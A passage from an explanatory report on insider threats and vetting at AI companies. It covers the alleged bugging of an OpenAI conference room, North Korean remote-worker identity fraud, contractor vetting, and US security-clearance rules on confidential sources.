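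The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Alfozan installed a recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI. Staff found it on about 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to take part in meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

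The complaint also describes the weeks before the discovery. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports that between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, their availability and where outside partners met OpenAI staff. It also says he was near the conference room eight times in September. ANI's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* reports that from 24 September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build, conceal and remotely operate a recorder. Investigators attribute those questions to Alfozan.

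On 5 October he allegedly went back into the room and looked behind the television. The recorder was gone, but a camera filmed him. OpenAI's security staff found a second, similar device that day in a bag he had left in another room. Forlini treats the return visit as a continued breakdown in security, since OpenAI said it restricted his access to parts of the office between 30 September and 9 October. But it is unclear whether the restriction came before the visit, and OpenAI was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI. Had the company confronted him on the first day, investigators would probably not have had that footage, which supports the argument that telling a suspect too early can lead to lost evidence.

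Prosecutors later said that Alfozan exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Alfozan agreed but said he would wait until his OpenAI stock vested. He had a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for 12 October. UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince* (2026) dates one of the recruiting messages to May 2026 and adds that the filing does not allege that the royal told him to record anyone or steal anything. Alfozan's lawyer attributed the planned move to family and immigration circumstances.

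That lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" in Mint's October article and pointed out that the government had not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His defence later portrayed him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI said it had no indications so far that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. It described its insider-risk programme as rigorous but declined to comment on its supervision process, according to La Nación's *Surgen más datos sobre el empleado de OpenAI que puso el micrófono*.

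The suspicion of spying has weakened since the arrest. When a judge refused bail on 19 October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both, and that more serious charges could follow, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). A month later they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November the same judge, Alex Tse, said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor.

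The government has not conceded the wider case. At the November hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because an engineer may have such material without having stolen it. Prosecutors also complained that the defence had wrongly presumed the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

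Prosecutors say Alfozan had more than 160 hours of audio and recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. The recorder behind the television was in place for at most three days, or 72 hours. If these figures are right, much of the recording happened earlier or on other devices. In that case, OpenAI's sweep found one recorder quickly, but only after weeks of recording. Prosecutors also say he uploaded some of the files to Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

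In the next table, the private contacts and the conduct inside OpenAI are allegations. The last column is again inference, except that a sweep did find the recorder.

| Signal | When it arose | Who knew | Check that might have surfaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees and five years at Meta | Before hiring in July 2025 | Universities, former managers | Reference or records search, though no earlier complaint is public |
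| Partner role at a Saudi venture capital firm | February 2025 | Anyone who read the firm's announcement | Web search, or outside-employment declaration |
| Contact with a Saudi royal | During 2025 and 2026 | Alfozan and the royal | Declaration of foreign contacts, if truthful |
| Offer to join a Saudi AI initiative | By May 2026 | The same two people | Declaration of job offers, if truthful |
| Questions about rooms, executives and partner meetings | August and September 2026 | Alfozan | Logs of the internal AI tool |
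| Repeated presence near the room | September 2026 | Perhaps people working nearby | Camera footage, or a colleague's report |
| Recorder behind the television | About 28 September 2026 | Alfozan | Physical sweep of the room |

### The partner role OpenAI could have found

RAED Ventures of Riyadh, the venture capital firm in the table, announced Alfozan as one of about twenty venture partners on 8 February 2025. 凤凰网's *揭秘被FBI逮捕的OpenAI员工* (2026), a Chinese article based on Fortune's reporting, says OpenAI would not tell the magazine whether it allows outside investment roles and did not provide its conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI may have missed the role, or it may have known about it and approved it.

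The Stanford Review's *Stanford’s Saudi Student Group Backed & Guided by OpenAI Spying Defendant*, an investigation by a student newspaper, adds that RAED's fund had received state money and that the firm had given a Saudi prince the same title two days earlier. It also cites a March 2025 post in which a leader of a Saudi student club thanked Alfozan for his support. The club denies receiving money from him. Alfozan faces no spying charge, despite the headline.

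A web search before hiring would probably have turned up the RAED announcement. OpenAI could then have asked what the role involved, whether he would give it up and whether RAED invested in AI companies. These questions are fair because he could answer them and OpenAI could ask the same of every applicant with an outside role. A recruiter also had some reason to ask about Saudi state links in particular, because in 2022 a jury had convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee who was sentenced to 42 months in prison, of spying for Saudi Arabia.

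The role would still have been poor grounds for refusing him. Engineers often advise or invest in start-ups, and some state funding does not make a firm an intelligence service. OpenAI could have required him to resign from RAED to take the job, but that would not have ended a private friendship or prevented a job offer the following year. He was also open about some of his Saudi connections. In September 2026, the month of the alleged recordings, he said on an Arabic-language podcast that he belonged to a group of technology workers who advised Saudi organisations.

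Former colleagues might also have known about RAED, but they would probably have mentioned it only if the recruiter asked about outside work. They might well have agreed with his lawyer about his character. Three long-standing friends have guaranteed half of his $1 million bond. They have far more to lose than someone who fills in a reference form, and their confidence in him is some evidence that he will appear for trial. It is little evidence of what he did in a conference room because, as far as anyone has reported, they did not work there with him.

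### Staff warnings about access inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had worried for years about how much a single insider could access. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, cited five people familiar with the company's practices who said staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

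Their main example was OpenAI's "monorepo", a single repository that held most of its code. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, because a thief had to know where to look, but AI agents can now search that much material. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where staff feared that a determined intruder could find it. Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

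In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken in and taken details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, so every employee could apparently read those details.

OpenAI disputes accounts of lax controls. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It says it now regularly reviews its internal tools and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. According to one of the unnamed sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August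 2026, before the recorder came to light.

The sources are anonymous and some of their complaints are old, but one recent incident supports them. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. Nothing public suggests that Alfozan misused the monorepo. The warnings are relevant to his case more generally, because narrower access, as in OpenAI's project "tents", limits what an employee the company has misjudged can leak.

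### Would stricter hiring checks have prevented either case?

A check before hiring would almost certainly not have kept Ding out of Google, because his documented misconduct began about three years after he was hired. Google could have turned him away only by applying a rule broad enough to exclude many honest engineers with similar careers.

The answer is less clear for Alfozan. If OpenAI had refused to hire anyone with a role at a foreign investment firm, it would not have hired him and, by the government's account, the recordings would not have happened. But OpenAI would have had to apply that rule to all its applicants, most of whom would never have planted anything. A narrower rule requiring applicants to declare such roles and give them up would have been fairer, but it might not have prevented the recordings.

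However, two prosecutions cannot show that hiring checks are useless, because people whom a company turned away had no chance to steal from it and so do not appear in such cases. Checks may also deter people from applying. Nobody can count the thefts that vetting prevented without knowing how many applicants the companies refused and what those people later did.

The evidence for later monitoring is more direct, because the alleged acts left traces as they happened. Ding moved files out of Google's network for 346 days. A limit on bulk uploads to personal accounts, or an alert that someone followed up, could have ended the copying in its first weeks. Narrower access would have helped less unless Google had restricted material he needed for his job.

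If OpenAI is right that Alfozan did not improperly take weights or code, either its access limits worked or he never tried to get past them. But he could apparently enter a room used for meetings that were closed to him, and the internal tool let staff search for who was meeting where. According to Antena 3, he also asked the tool about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with a Saudi ministry. Limiting its answers to meetings that an employee had reason to know about would have made planning harder.

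Monitoring also flags innocent people. Suppose that at a hypothetical company of 5,000 staff, one person in a hundred asks the internal tool in a given month where executives meet. An alert on that question alone would flag 50 people, most of them trying to book a room. If cameras also showed one person in fifty repeatedly outside a restricted room, and the two habits were unrelated, an alert that required both would flag about one innocent person a month, whom an investigator could clear with a short conversation. Executive assistants would routinely do both, so the company would have to take people's jobs into account.

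Access limits slow research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. This helps explain why a company might prefer stricter hiring to tighter access, since a background check delays one candidate by a few days, while restricting access to code inconveniences every engineer each week.

In both cases, the allegations about conduct have also held up better than those about loyalty. Ding's theft convictions survived, but his espionage convictions did not. Prosecutors say they have hundreds of Alfozan's recordings, but they have charged no offence involving Saudi Arabia. Investigators had search warrants, seized devices and months of time, and still struggled to establish whom either man meant to help. A referee on a twenty-minute call is much less able to judge a former colleague's loyalties.

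Colleagues face the same pressures as referees and may have the same prejudices, but after someone is hired they can give more useful information than referees if the company asks about things they have seen. A security team can check a report that an employee's badge is in use while he is abroad, or that he keeps waiting outside a room he has no reason to enter. It can do very little with an impression that he is more loyal to another country.

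## Remote contractors hired under false identities

Google and OpenAI knew whom they had hired, but hundreds of other American companies have hired remote software workers who were not the people named in their applications. Many were North Koreans whose government wanted them to earn foreign currency for its weapons programmes. This could also happen to an AI developer with remote staff or contractors, and a background check or reference is of little use if it describes someone other than the person hired.

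### How the companies came to hire them

The workers applied for remote jobs under the names of real Americans, using identities they had stolen, bought or borrowed. The employer then sent a laptop to an American address, where a paid accomplice kept it running so someone abroad could use it remotely. Investigators call a home full of such machines a laptop farm. The FBI said in July 2025 guidance that some accomplices attended online interviews for the workers, while others set up front companies that claimed to supply short-term technical contractors.

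Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped workers get jobs at 309 American businesses, including a Silicon Valley technology company and an aerospace manufacturer. She labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the identity that went with it. Investigators seized more than 90 of the laptops. The workers also applied for jobs at two government agencies, mostly without success, but the IRS does not explain why those applications failed.

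In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, along with two indictments. One indictment concerned a network that Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey helped run. Both men pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced them in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The other indictment accuses four North Koreans of a scheme to steal virtual currency from two companies that had hired some of them.

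| Case | Companies | Identities | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 American, 2 foreign | 68 stolen | Over $17 million in revenue | 102 months in prison |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | At least 80 stolen | Over $5 million in revenue | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Four North Koreans charged in Georgia | 2 | Stolen and invented | About $915,000 in virtual currency, allegedly stolen | At large in June 2025 |

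In November 2025 the Justice Department announced four guilty pleas and more than $15 million in civil forfeitures in further cases, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025).

Chapman's scheme brought in about $55,000 per company. American software engineers usually earn more than that in a year, so many of the jobs probably lasted only months. In early 2024 someone in the Wang network also took files, including export-controlled military data, from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Much of the workers' income appeared in tax and social security records under the names of the Americans they impersonated. Those Americans could face tax demands for jobs they never held, or awkward questions at their next background check.

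Nobody knows the full scale of these schemes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, cites an estimate that they earn North Korea $800 million a year. It also cites a 220% rise in the number of infiltrated companies over twelve months. The 220% figure comes from unnamed threat intelligence groups, and better detection could account for part of the rise.

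### A clean record for the wrong person

*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes how KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, recruited a software engineer for its internal AI team. Recruiters interviewed the candidate four times by video and confirmed that he matched the photograph in his application. His background check came back clear. At 9.55 pm on 15 July 2024, after he had received his laptop, security software raised an alert about it. He told the security team that he was trying to fix a slow router, said he could not take a call and then stopped replying. The team isolated the laptop at about 10.20 pm.

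The background check was accurate, but it described a real American whose name the applicant was using. The identity document was also real, except that someone had replaced the photograph, as Sjouwerman explained in *North Korean IT Worker Threat* (October 2024). The recruiters were therefore comparing the man on camera with a picture that he or his associates had supplied.

An agency that searches records under a name can establish that the named person exists, holds a degree and has no convictions. To find out whether the applicant is that person, somebody has to compare the applicant's face or fingerprints with a record the applicant did not provide. KnowBe4's check did produce one clue, inconsistent names, but the company hired the applicant anyway.

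Sjouwerman thinks the man on camera had very likely held the jobs on his CV and done the work. The interviewers may therefore have judged his ability correctly without knowing who he was.

### References from invented colleagues

KnowBe4 had checked the man's references only by email. Roger Grimes, who works for the company, told the business news site The Daily Upside that the people behind the scheme had fabricated the references, which looked legitimate at first. OpenAI's case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes accounts whose users also faked references, inventing both job applicants and people to vouch for them. OpenAI banned the accounts. It could not determine where the users were, but their behaviour resembled the North Korean schemes.

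If nobody verifies the referees, a reference check can slightly increase the proportion of impostors among the remaining applicants. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, all with invented referees who praise them, and 90% of the 990 honest applicants get a good reference. An employer that rejects everyone without a good reference keeps 10 impostors and 891 honest applicants. The proportion of impostors rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, because the check has removed only honest people. Promising the referees confidentiality would not help, because it only encourages real referees to share doubts they would otherwise withhold.

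Recommendations from inside a company can fail in the same way. According to the Georgia indictment, a Serbian virtual-currency company hired "Peter Xiao" on the recommendation of an employee it knew as "Bryan Cho". Prosecutors say both men were North Koreans using aliases. An employer has good reason to trust an employee's recommendation over a stranger's only if it knows who the employee is.

The usual remedy, which Welling and colleagues recommend, is to find the referee's contact details independently. The FBI also advises employers to confirm past jobs directly with the companies. A recruiter who calls a former employer's switchboard and asks for the manager will not be fooled by an invented manager. KnowBe4 now insists on a phone call and checks whether the referee's number is an internet phone number, which is common in fraudulent applications. Many honest people use such numbers too,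 so finding one is a reason to look further rather than to reject the applicant.

Calling a referee on an independently found number does not rule out a stolen identity. If an impostor has taken a real engineer's name and career, her former manager may answer the phone and honestly praise her, even though she never applied for the job. To check that the applicant is the person the manager knew, the recruiter could bring them together on a short video call. The applicant would then know that the manager had given a reference, so the recruiter should ask for the manager's opinion in a separate, private call.

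These calls take time, and they can harm an applicant whose current employer doesn't know she is looking for another job. A recruiter could call earlier employers first and wait to call the current one until the applicant has a conditional offer.

### What AI developers have reported

AI developers have written about these schemes mainly as suppliers of the chatbots the applicants used, not as employers. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that North Korean operatives were using its model Claude to get and keep jobs at technology companies. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job, and 10% was interview preparation. Anthropic concluded that the operatives could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude, and it banned their accounts. Its claim that some worked at Fortune 500 companies came from public reporting.

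The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning with allied governments, instead describes workers who often have high-level technical skills. Both descriptions may be right, because Anthropic sees only what people ask Claude, and they tend to ask about things they find difficult. A skilled worker who rarely needed Claude would barely show up in Anthropic's data.

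Still, if some unskilled applicants can now pass technical interviews with a chatbot's help, remote interviews are weaker evidence of competence than they used to be. Chatbots can also help applicants answer casual questions. KnowBe4 trains recruiters who suspect an applicant to ask questions such as where someone who claims to be from Seattle likes to eat there. Anthropic found operatives using Claude to research cultural references, and they could look up a restaurant just as easily. An honest applicant who is nervous or rarely eats out might give a worse answer.

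In a second case study under the same title, from June 2025, OpenAI described attempts to automate CV writing. It also distinguished core operators from people who may have completed applications for them as contractors. An employer might therefore deal with several people using one name. OpenAI could not assess how often the applications succeeded.

The case studies listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) include scams and covert influence operations, but none of their titles mentions job applicants. This is poor evidence that the schemes are declining, because developers may prefer to publish unfamiliar cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that it selected notable and novel activity rather than typical misuse. The governments' alert of July 2026 still warned that North Korean workers were expanding their activities globally.

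### When a supplier does the vetting

The FBI warns that companies that outsource IT work can be more vulnerable to North Korean workers using false identities because they are not directly involved in hiring. AI developers are in this position when a staffing or data-labelling firm supplies their contractors. The FBI also calls contract work a common way for North Korean workers to find jobs.

If a supplier sends a developer a list of people who will grade training data, with "passed" beside each name, the developer cannot tell whether someone compared each grader's face with a passport or only searched for the name in a database. It also cannot tell whether the person who passed is the one who later logs in. A supplier paid for each hour its graders work loses income while it checks them, but the developer bears much of the damage if the check fails.

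A contract can reduce this problem. Welling and colleagues recommend investigating suppliers and putting security commitments in their contracts. In January 2025 the FBI advised companies to verify that staffing firms have robust hiring practices and to audit them routinely. Given the failures described above, the contract could require the supplier to tell the developer which identity check each worker passed and who carried it out, and to find referees' phone numbers independently. It could also require the supplier to get permission before replacing a worker or subcontracting the work, and to report a suspected impostor within a day.

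The developer also needs to check whether the supplier does what it promised. If 10 of a supplier's 2,000 graders are impostors, and the developer rechecks 100 graders at random with a test that never fails, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one impostor. Rechecking 300 raises the chance to about 80%. The supplier will probably raise its prices to cover some of the cost of rechecking, but an audit of paperwork alone could miss all ten impostors.

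Under such an arrangement, the supplier or its background-check agency may keep the passport scans, home addresses and referees' comments, while the developer keeps only the results. This avoids leaving copies of workers' passports with every client, but one firm may hold thousands of files under security the developer does not control. The contract should specify who may open the files, when the supplier must delete them and who tells the workers about a leak. Consent and disclosure rules for background reports may limit what the two companies can agree to.

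Leaked vetting files could help other impostors. Sjouwerman reports that North Korean workers obtain some of their identities from stolen data available online, and a vetting file contains much of what they need. A leak could also expose referees who spoke in confidence, and a candidate might learn from a stranger what a former manager had said about her.

Deleting the scans after the check would limit the damage. But the FBI advises companies to keep images of workers to compare with the person who appears at later meetings, because sometimes one person passes the interview and another does the job. A supplier could keep a photograph until the contract ends and delete the passport scan and the referees' comments earlier.

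### Stronger checks and their costs

The most direct remedy is to meet the worker in person. NIST, the American standards institute, describes how to do this in its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. At the highest of three levels, the applicant proves their identity on site in front of a trained agent, and the organisation collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image, which it can use later to check that it is dealing with the same person. NIST wrote the guidelines for online government services, so private employers can use the method but are not required to.

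KnowBe4 decided against in-person interviews for every hire, partly because the process "will not scale". Suppose a supplier needs 2,000 graders for a three-month project, and an identity session costs $60 and takes half a day of each grader's time. The sessions would cost the supplier $120,000 and take 1,000 days of the graders' time. Two 20-minute reference calls for each grader would add about 1,300 hours. These checks are hard to justify for people who see only sample questions, but the money and time required would be small for a few dozen contractors who can use an unreleased model.

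Even meeting a worker in person can fail to expose a false identity. According to the 2026 alert, North Korean workers increasingly use other people to attend interviews and even meet clients in person. Sjouwerman knows of individuals who got around in-person laptop collection and drug tests. He believes the worker at KnowBe4 would have been stopped by a cheaper measure that the company now uses, which is to send equipment only to the address on the application or to a shop that checks the recipient's identity.

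KnowBe4 also gives new employees no access to the systems that run its products, and it says the impostor took no data. The FBI advises employers not to grant any access until the background check is complete, but that would not have helped KnowBe4, because the impostor's check had come back clear. Access restrictions slow down new engineers, and a thief can wait until they are lifted. In the Georgia case, prosecutors say the two men accused of the thefts first gained their employers' trust and then received work that gave them access to virtual currency. The alleged thefts came about nine months after one man was hired and fifteen months after the other was.

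Stricter checks can also harm honest applicants. American law prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, and Welling and colleagues warn against demanding extra documents when verifying the right to work or hiring only US citizens without a legal basis. A citizens-only rule would have excluded honest foreigners without stopping the impostors, who claimed to be American. Welling and colleagues advise applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles and acting on objective signs, such as a login from an unexplained location.

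Objective signs can still point to an innocent person. A company can face penalties under American sanctions for unknowingly paying a North Korean worker, so Welling and colleagues suggest that employers take legal advice before paying a suspect and consider withholding the money. An honest contractor who logs in from an unexpected place while visiting her parents could lose her access and her pay at once. But unlike an engineer whose former manager has secretly accused her, she may be able to clear herself in an afternoon with an in-person identity check, which the company can request without exposing a confidential source.

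## The American security clearance and its confidential sources

When the United States government decides whether someone may see classified information, it questions their colleagues, friends and neighbours in confidence, much as an employer does in a reference check. But the government publishes its rules, including what an investigator may promise a source and how an official should treat an unproved doubt, two points that the AI developers' privacy notices don't cover.

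A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may have access to classified information, and no private company can grant one. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) reserve these decisions for federal agencies with the legal authority to make them, and apply to all such agencies. The guidelines are a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, and are usually called SEAD 4.

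A company can sponsor someone for a clearance only if they need classified information for government work, so an AI developer cannot get its staff cleared just because its model weights are valuable. The advertisements for clearance specialists suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have cleared staff or expect to, but it is unclear how many. A developer may copy parts of the government's process or get official help with its own checks, but neither gives its staff a clearance.

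### How one applicant gets a clearance

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example, whose former manager believes she copied a folder of code, now works at another AI developer. The company wants her to install a model on a classified government network, so it sponsors her for a security clearance.

The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued jointly by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management, require agencies to first rate the risk and sensitivity of every position, including those that contractors fill. A higher rating means a deeper investigation of the person who fills the position.

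The engineer then fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, education, finances, drug use, arrests and foreign contacts, and names people who know her well. NBIB's *Record Providers*, a 2019 notice from the bureau that then ran background investigations, told sources that each investigation had the subject's "full knowledge and consent", which a back-channel call usually lacks. A lie on the form counts against her even if the truth would have been harmless, because SEAD 4 treats deliberate falsification as a possible sign that someone will not protect secrets.

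Investigators search criminal, financial and other records. Once they complete the most productive searches, the agency may let the applicant start work, and may give her temporary access to classified information, before the investigation ends. The FBI advises private employers to do the opposite. Starting early saves months of waiting, but the applicant may first log in before investigators have finished the interviews.

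For the more sensitive positions, investigators interview an applicant's former managers, colleagues and neighbours, and the people she named. Because applicants tend to name friends, investigators also ask these people who else knows her. Interviewing those further contacts is like taking a back-channel reference, except that the applicant has agreed to the inquiry. The engineer's form lists her former manager as a supervisor, and he mentions the folder when an investigator visits him.

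An adjudicator, an official trained to weigh such files, then compares the findings with the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. The folder is relevant to the guideline on protected information and perhaps to the one on personal conduct. The adjudicator must consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, why she did it and how likely she is to do it again, along with five other factors. SEAD 4 calls this weighing of a person's whole life, good and bad, the "whole-person concept".

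The directive also requires the adjudicator to resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security if the evidence remains unclear. The decision could therefore go against the engineer even if the adjudicator thinks she probably did nothing wrong. But if specific precautions could control the risk, the adjudicator may recommend access with a recorded exception, and a less serious concern may end in approval with a warning.

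Several facts in the Alfozan case would have come up under the guideline on foreign influence. It lists as concerns substantial business interests abroad, contacts that create a heightened risk of manipulation, and failure to disclose foreign associations when the rules require it. He did not face these questions at OpenAI as part of a clearance, which is ordinarily open only to US citizens. The guideline also lists facts in an applicant's favour, such as a relationship that is unlikely to force a choice between two countries. SEAD 4 forbids discrimination by national origin but tells adjudicators to consider which country a contact lives in. If two applicants have done nothing wrong, one with parents in China will probably still have more to explain than one with parents in Canada.

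### Checks after approval

If the engineer gets her clearance, the agency enrols her in continuous vetting for as long as she works for the government or on its behalf. Automated searches look for new events such as an arrest, and when there is an alert, the agency must decide whether to investigate further and whether she should keep her access. The agency also considers what she reports herself. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* lists a separate directive on what cleared people must report and another on the use of public social media posts.

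In May 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency ended periodic reinvestigations for defence contractors' staff in continuous vetting (Smith, 2026, *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*). These staff now update their questionnaire every five years instead. Reinvestigations could include new interviews, so the agency will probably rely less on what colleagues and other acquaintances think and more on databases and self-reports.

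Continuous vetting would have suited the Ding case better than a single check in 2019, but searches of government and commercial records would not have revealed his uploads, because only Google had the logs of them.

### What an investigator may promise

The investigator starts the former manager's interview by warning him that the applicant may later obtain both what he says and his identity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel Investigations* (2024) requires this warning for everyone interviewed. The manager can then ask for a pledge to keep his identity confidential. The investigator may grant the request, or offer a pledge unprompted if it seems necessary to get the information, but must not suggest that the manager ask for one. Unless the investigator gives a pledge, the manager cannot assume he has one.

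An AI developer that promised every referee confidentiality would therefore be more secretive than the federal government, which has stronger reasons for secrecy. However, sources in a clearance investigation can request confidentiality, so the practical difference depends on how often they ask and how readily investigators agree.

The pledge has legal force because of an exemption in the Privacy Act of 1974, which otherwise gives people access to federal files about themselves. Exemption (k)(5) covers material that an agency collected solely to judge someone's suitability for federal employment, military service, federal contracts or access to classified information. The agency may withhold it "only to the extent that" disclosure would identify a source who received "an express promise" of confidentiality. An implied promise is enough for information collected before 27 September 1975.

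An implied promise can be hard to prove. *Londrigan v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1983) concerned a background investigation from 1961, and the FBI found only one indication of an express promise in its documents. It located six of the eight agents who did the interviews. None of them remembered the investigation, but each swore that he had conducted all his interviews on the understanding that they were confidential. The court rejected an automatic exemption for such interviews but accepted that agents who followed a policy of confidentiality had made an implied promise. The newer rule avoids this problem by requiring somebody to make the promise at the time.

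In its 2020 overview of the Privacy Act, the Department of Justice describes (k)(5) as one of the Act's most hotly debated provisions, because it gives qualifying sources absolute protection, however badly their information harms the applicant. A federal appeals court has told agencies to use the exemption sparingly, though it allows them to decide that a whole category of sources needs promises of confidentiality. Courts have disagreed about whether the exemption still applies when the applicant already knows who the source is.

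### What the applicant can still read

The exemption protects the source's identity but not everything the source said. The engineer can request her file from the government, though in most of the United States she usually could not request a private employer's notes. The Defense Department has a form for these requests, which it revised in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Refines Form for Peeking at Your Security Clearance Files* (2026).

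If the manager was not promised confidentiality, (k)(5) gives the agency no ground to withhold his name or his words. If he was, whether the agency can withhold a remark depends on how many people could have made it. The remarks below are invented, and the last column shows how the wording of the exemption applies to each.

| The manager's remark | Who could have made it | What she would probably receive |
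|---|---|---|
| She often finished work late | Most of her team | The full remark, without his name |
| She left her laptop unlocked in the open office | Anyone on the floor | The full remark, without his name |
| I warned her about passwords in her annual review | Only her manager | The concern about passwords, without the review |
| A colleague told me she copied a folder in her last month | Two or three people | Little or nothing about the folder |

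In the last row, she has the same problem she had with a private employer, because the details of the allegation point to the person who made it. The agency can release harmless complaints in full and still withhold the sentence she most needs to answer.

If she does learn about the folder, (k)(5) does not stop her from asking the agency to correct its record, and she could send the message in which her former employer allowed her to keep the code. But the agency might instead rely on exemption (k)(2), which can be broader and applies when it is investigating specific allegations of illegal activity. So what she may read could depend on whether the agency treats the folder as a doubt about her character or as a possible theft.

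### An engineer and the witnesses he never met

A person who is about to lose a career because of a file has a different claim to fairness from a person who wants to read it. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the threat to a career in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, joined a private manufacturer, ERCO, in 1937 and rose to general manager. The company credited him with an electronic flight simulator and a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. The armed services had cleared him three times, twice at the Top Secret level.

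In late 1951 a military board revoked Greene's clearances, alleging that between 1942 and 1947 he had associated with communists, visited Russian officials and attended a dinner given by a communist front. Greene replied that the supposed communists were friends of his former wife, whose politics had helped end their marriage, and that he had gone to the Russian embassy to sell ERCO's products. Company executives confirmed the sales visits. The government called no witnesses, but the questions made it obvious that the appeal board was relying on confidential reports. In January 1952 the appeal board restored his access to Secret work.

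Fifteen months later, the Secretary of the Navy reviewed the case, overrode the decision without a hearing and told ERCO to exclude Greene from its classified projects. ERCO had no other work for a general manager and dismissed him. He had earned $18,000 a year, and the best job he could find, as a draftsman in an architectural firm, paid $4,400.

A new board heard the case in 1954. Much of the information was the same, but this board upheld the Navy. The charges included Greene's investment in a Washington radio station whose news allegedly followed the communist line. Greene said he had invested because he liked classical music, and the station later became known as "Washington's 'Good Music Station'". Several Supreme Court justices had attended the same suspect dinner as Greene. Board members asked his witnesses whether his former home had beds without mattresses, and whether his ex-wife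 "slept on a board in order to keep the common touch".

Some of the unseen witnesses were apparently old friends of Greene's. One had told investigators that he did not think Greene was a communist, but had the impression that Greene's wife influenced him. Given the chance, Greene could have asked what he himself had said to give that impression, when he had said it, and whether the friend had fallen out with Greene's wife. The answers might have changed how much weight the statement deserved. Board members could not question the friend either, because they normally saw only an investigator's summary. A Defense Department official had admitted to a Senate subcommittee that such reports might contain second-, third- or fourth-hand hearsay.

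In 1956, nearly three years after he lost his job, Greene received a letter with the board's findings. One was that his credibility as a witness was doubtful, which no one had alleged before.

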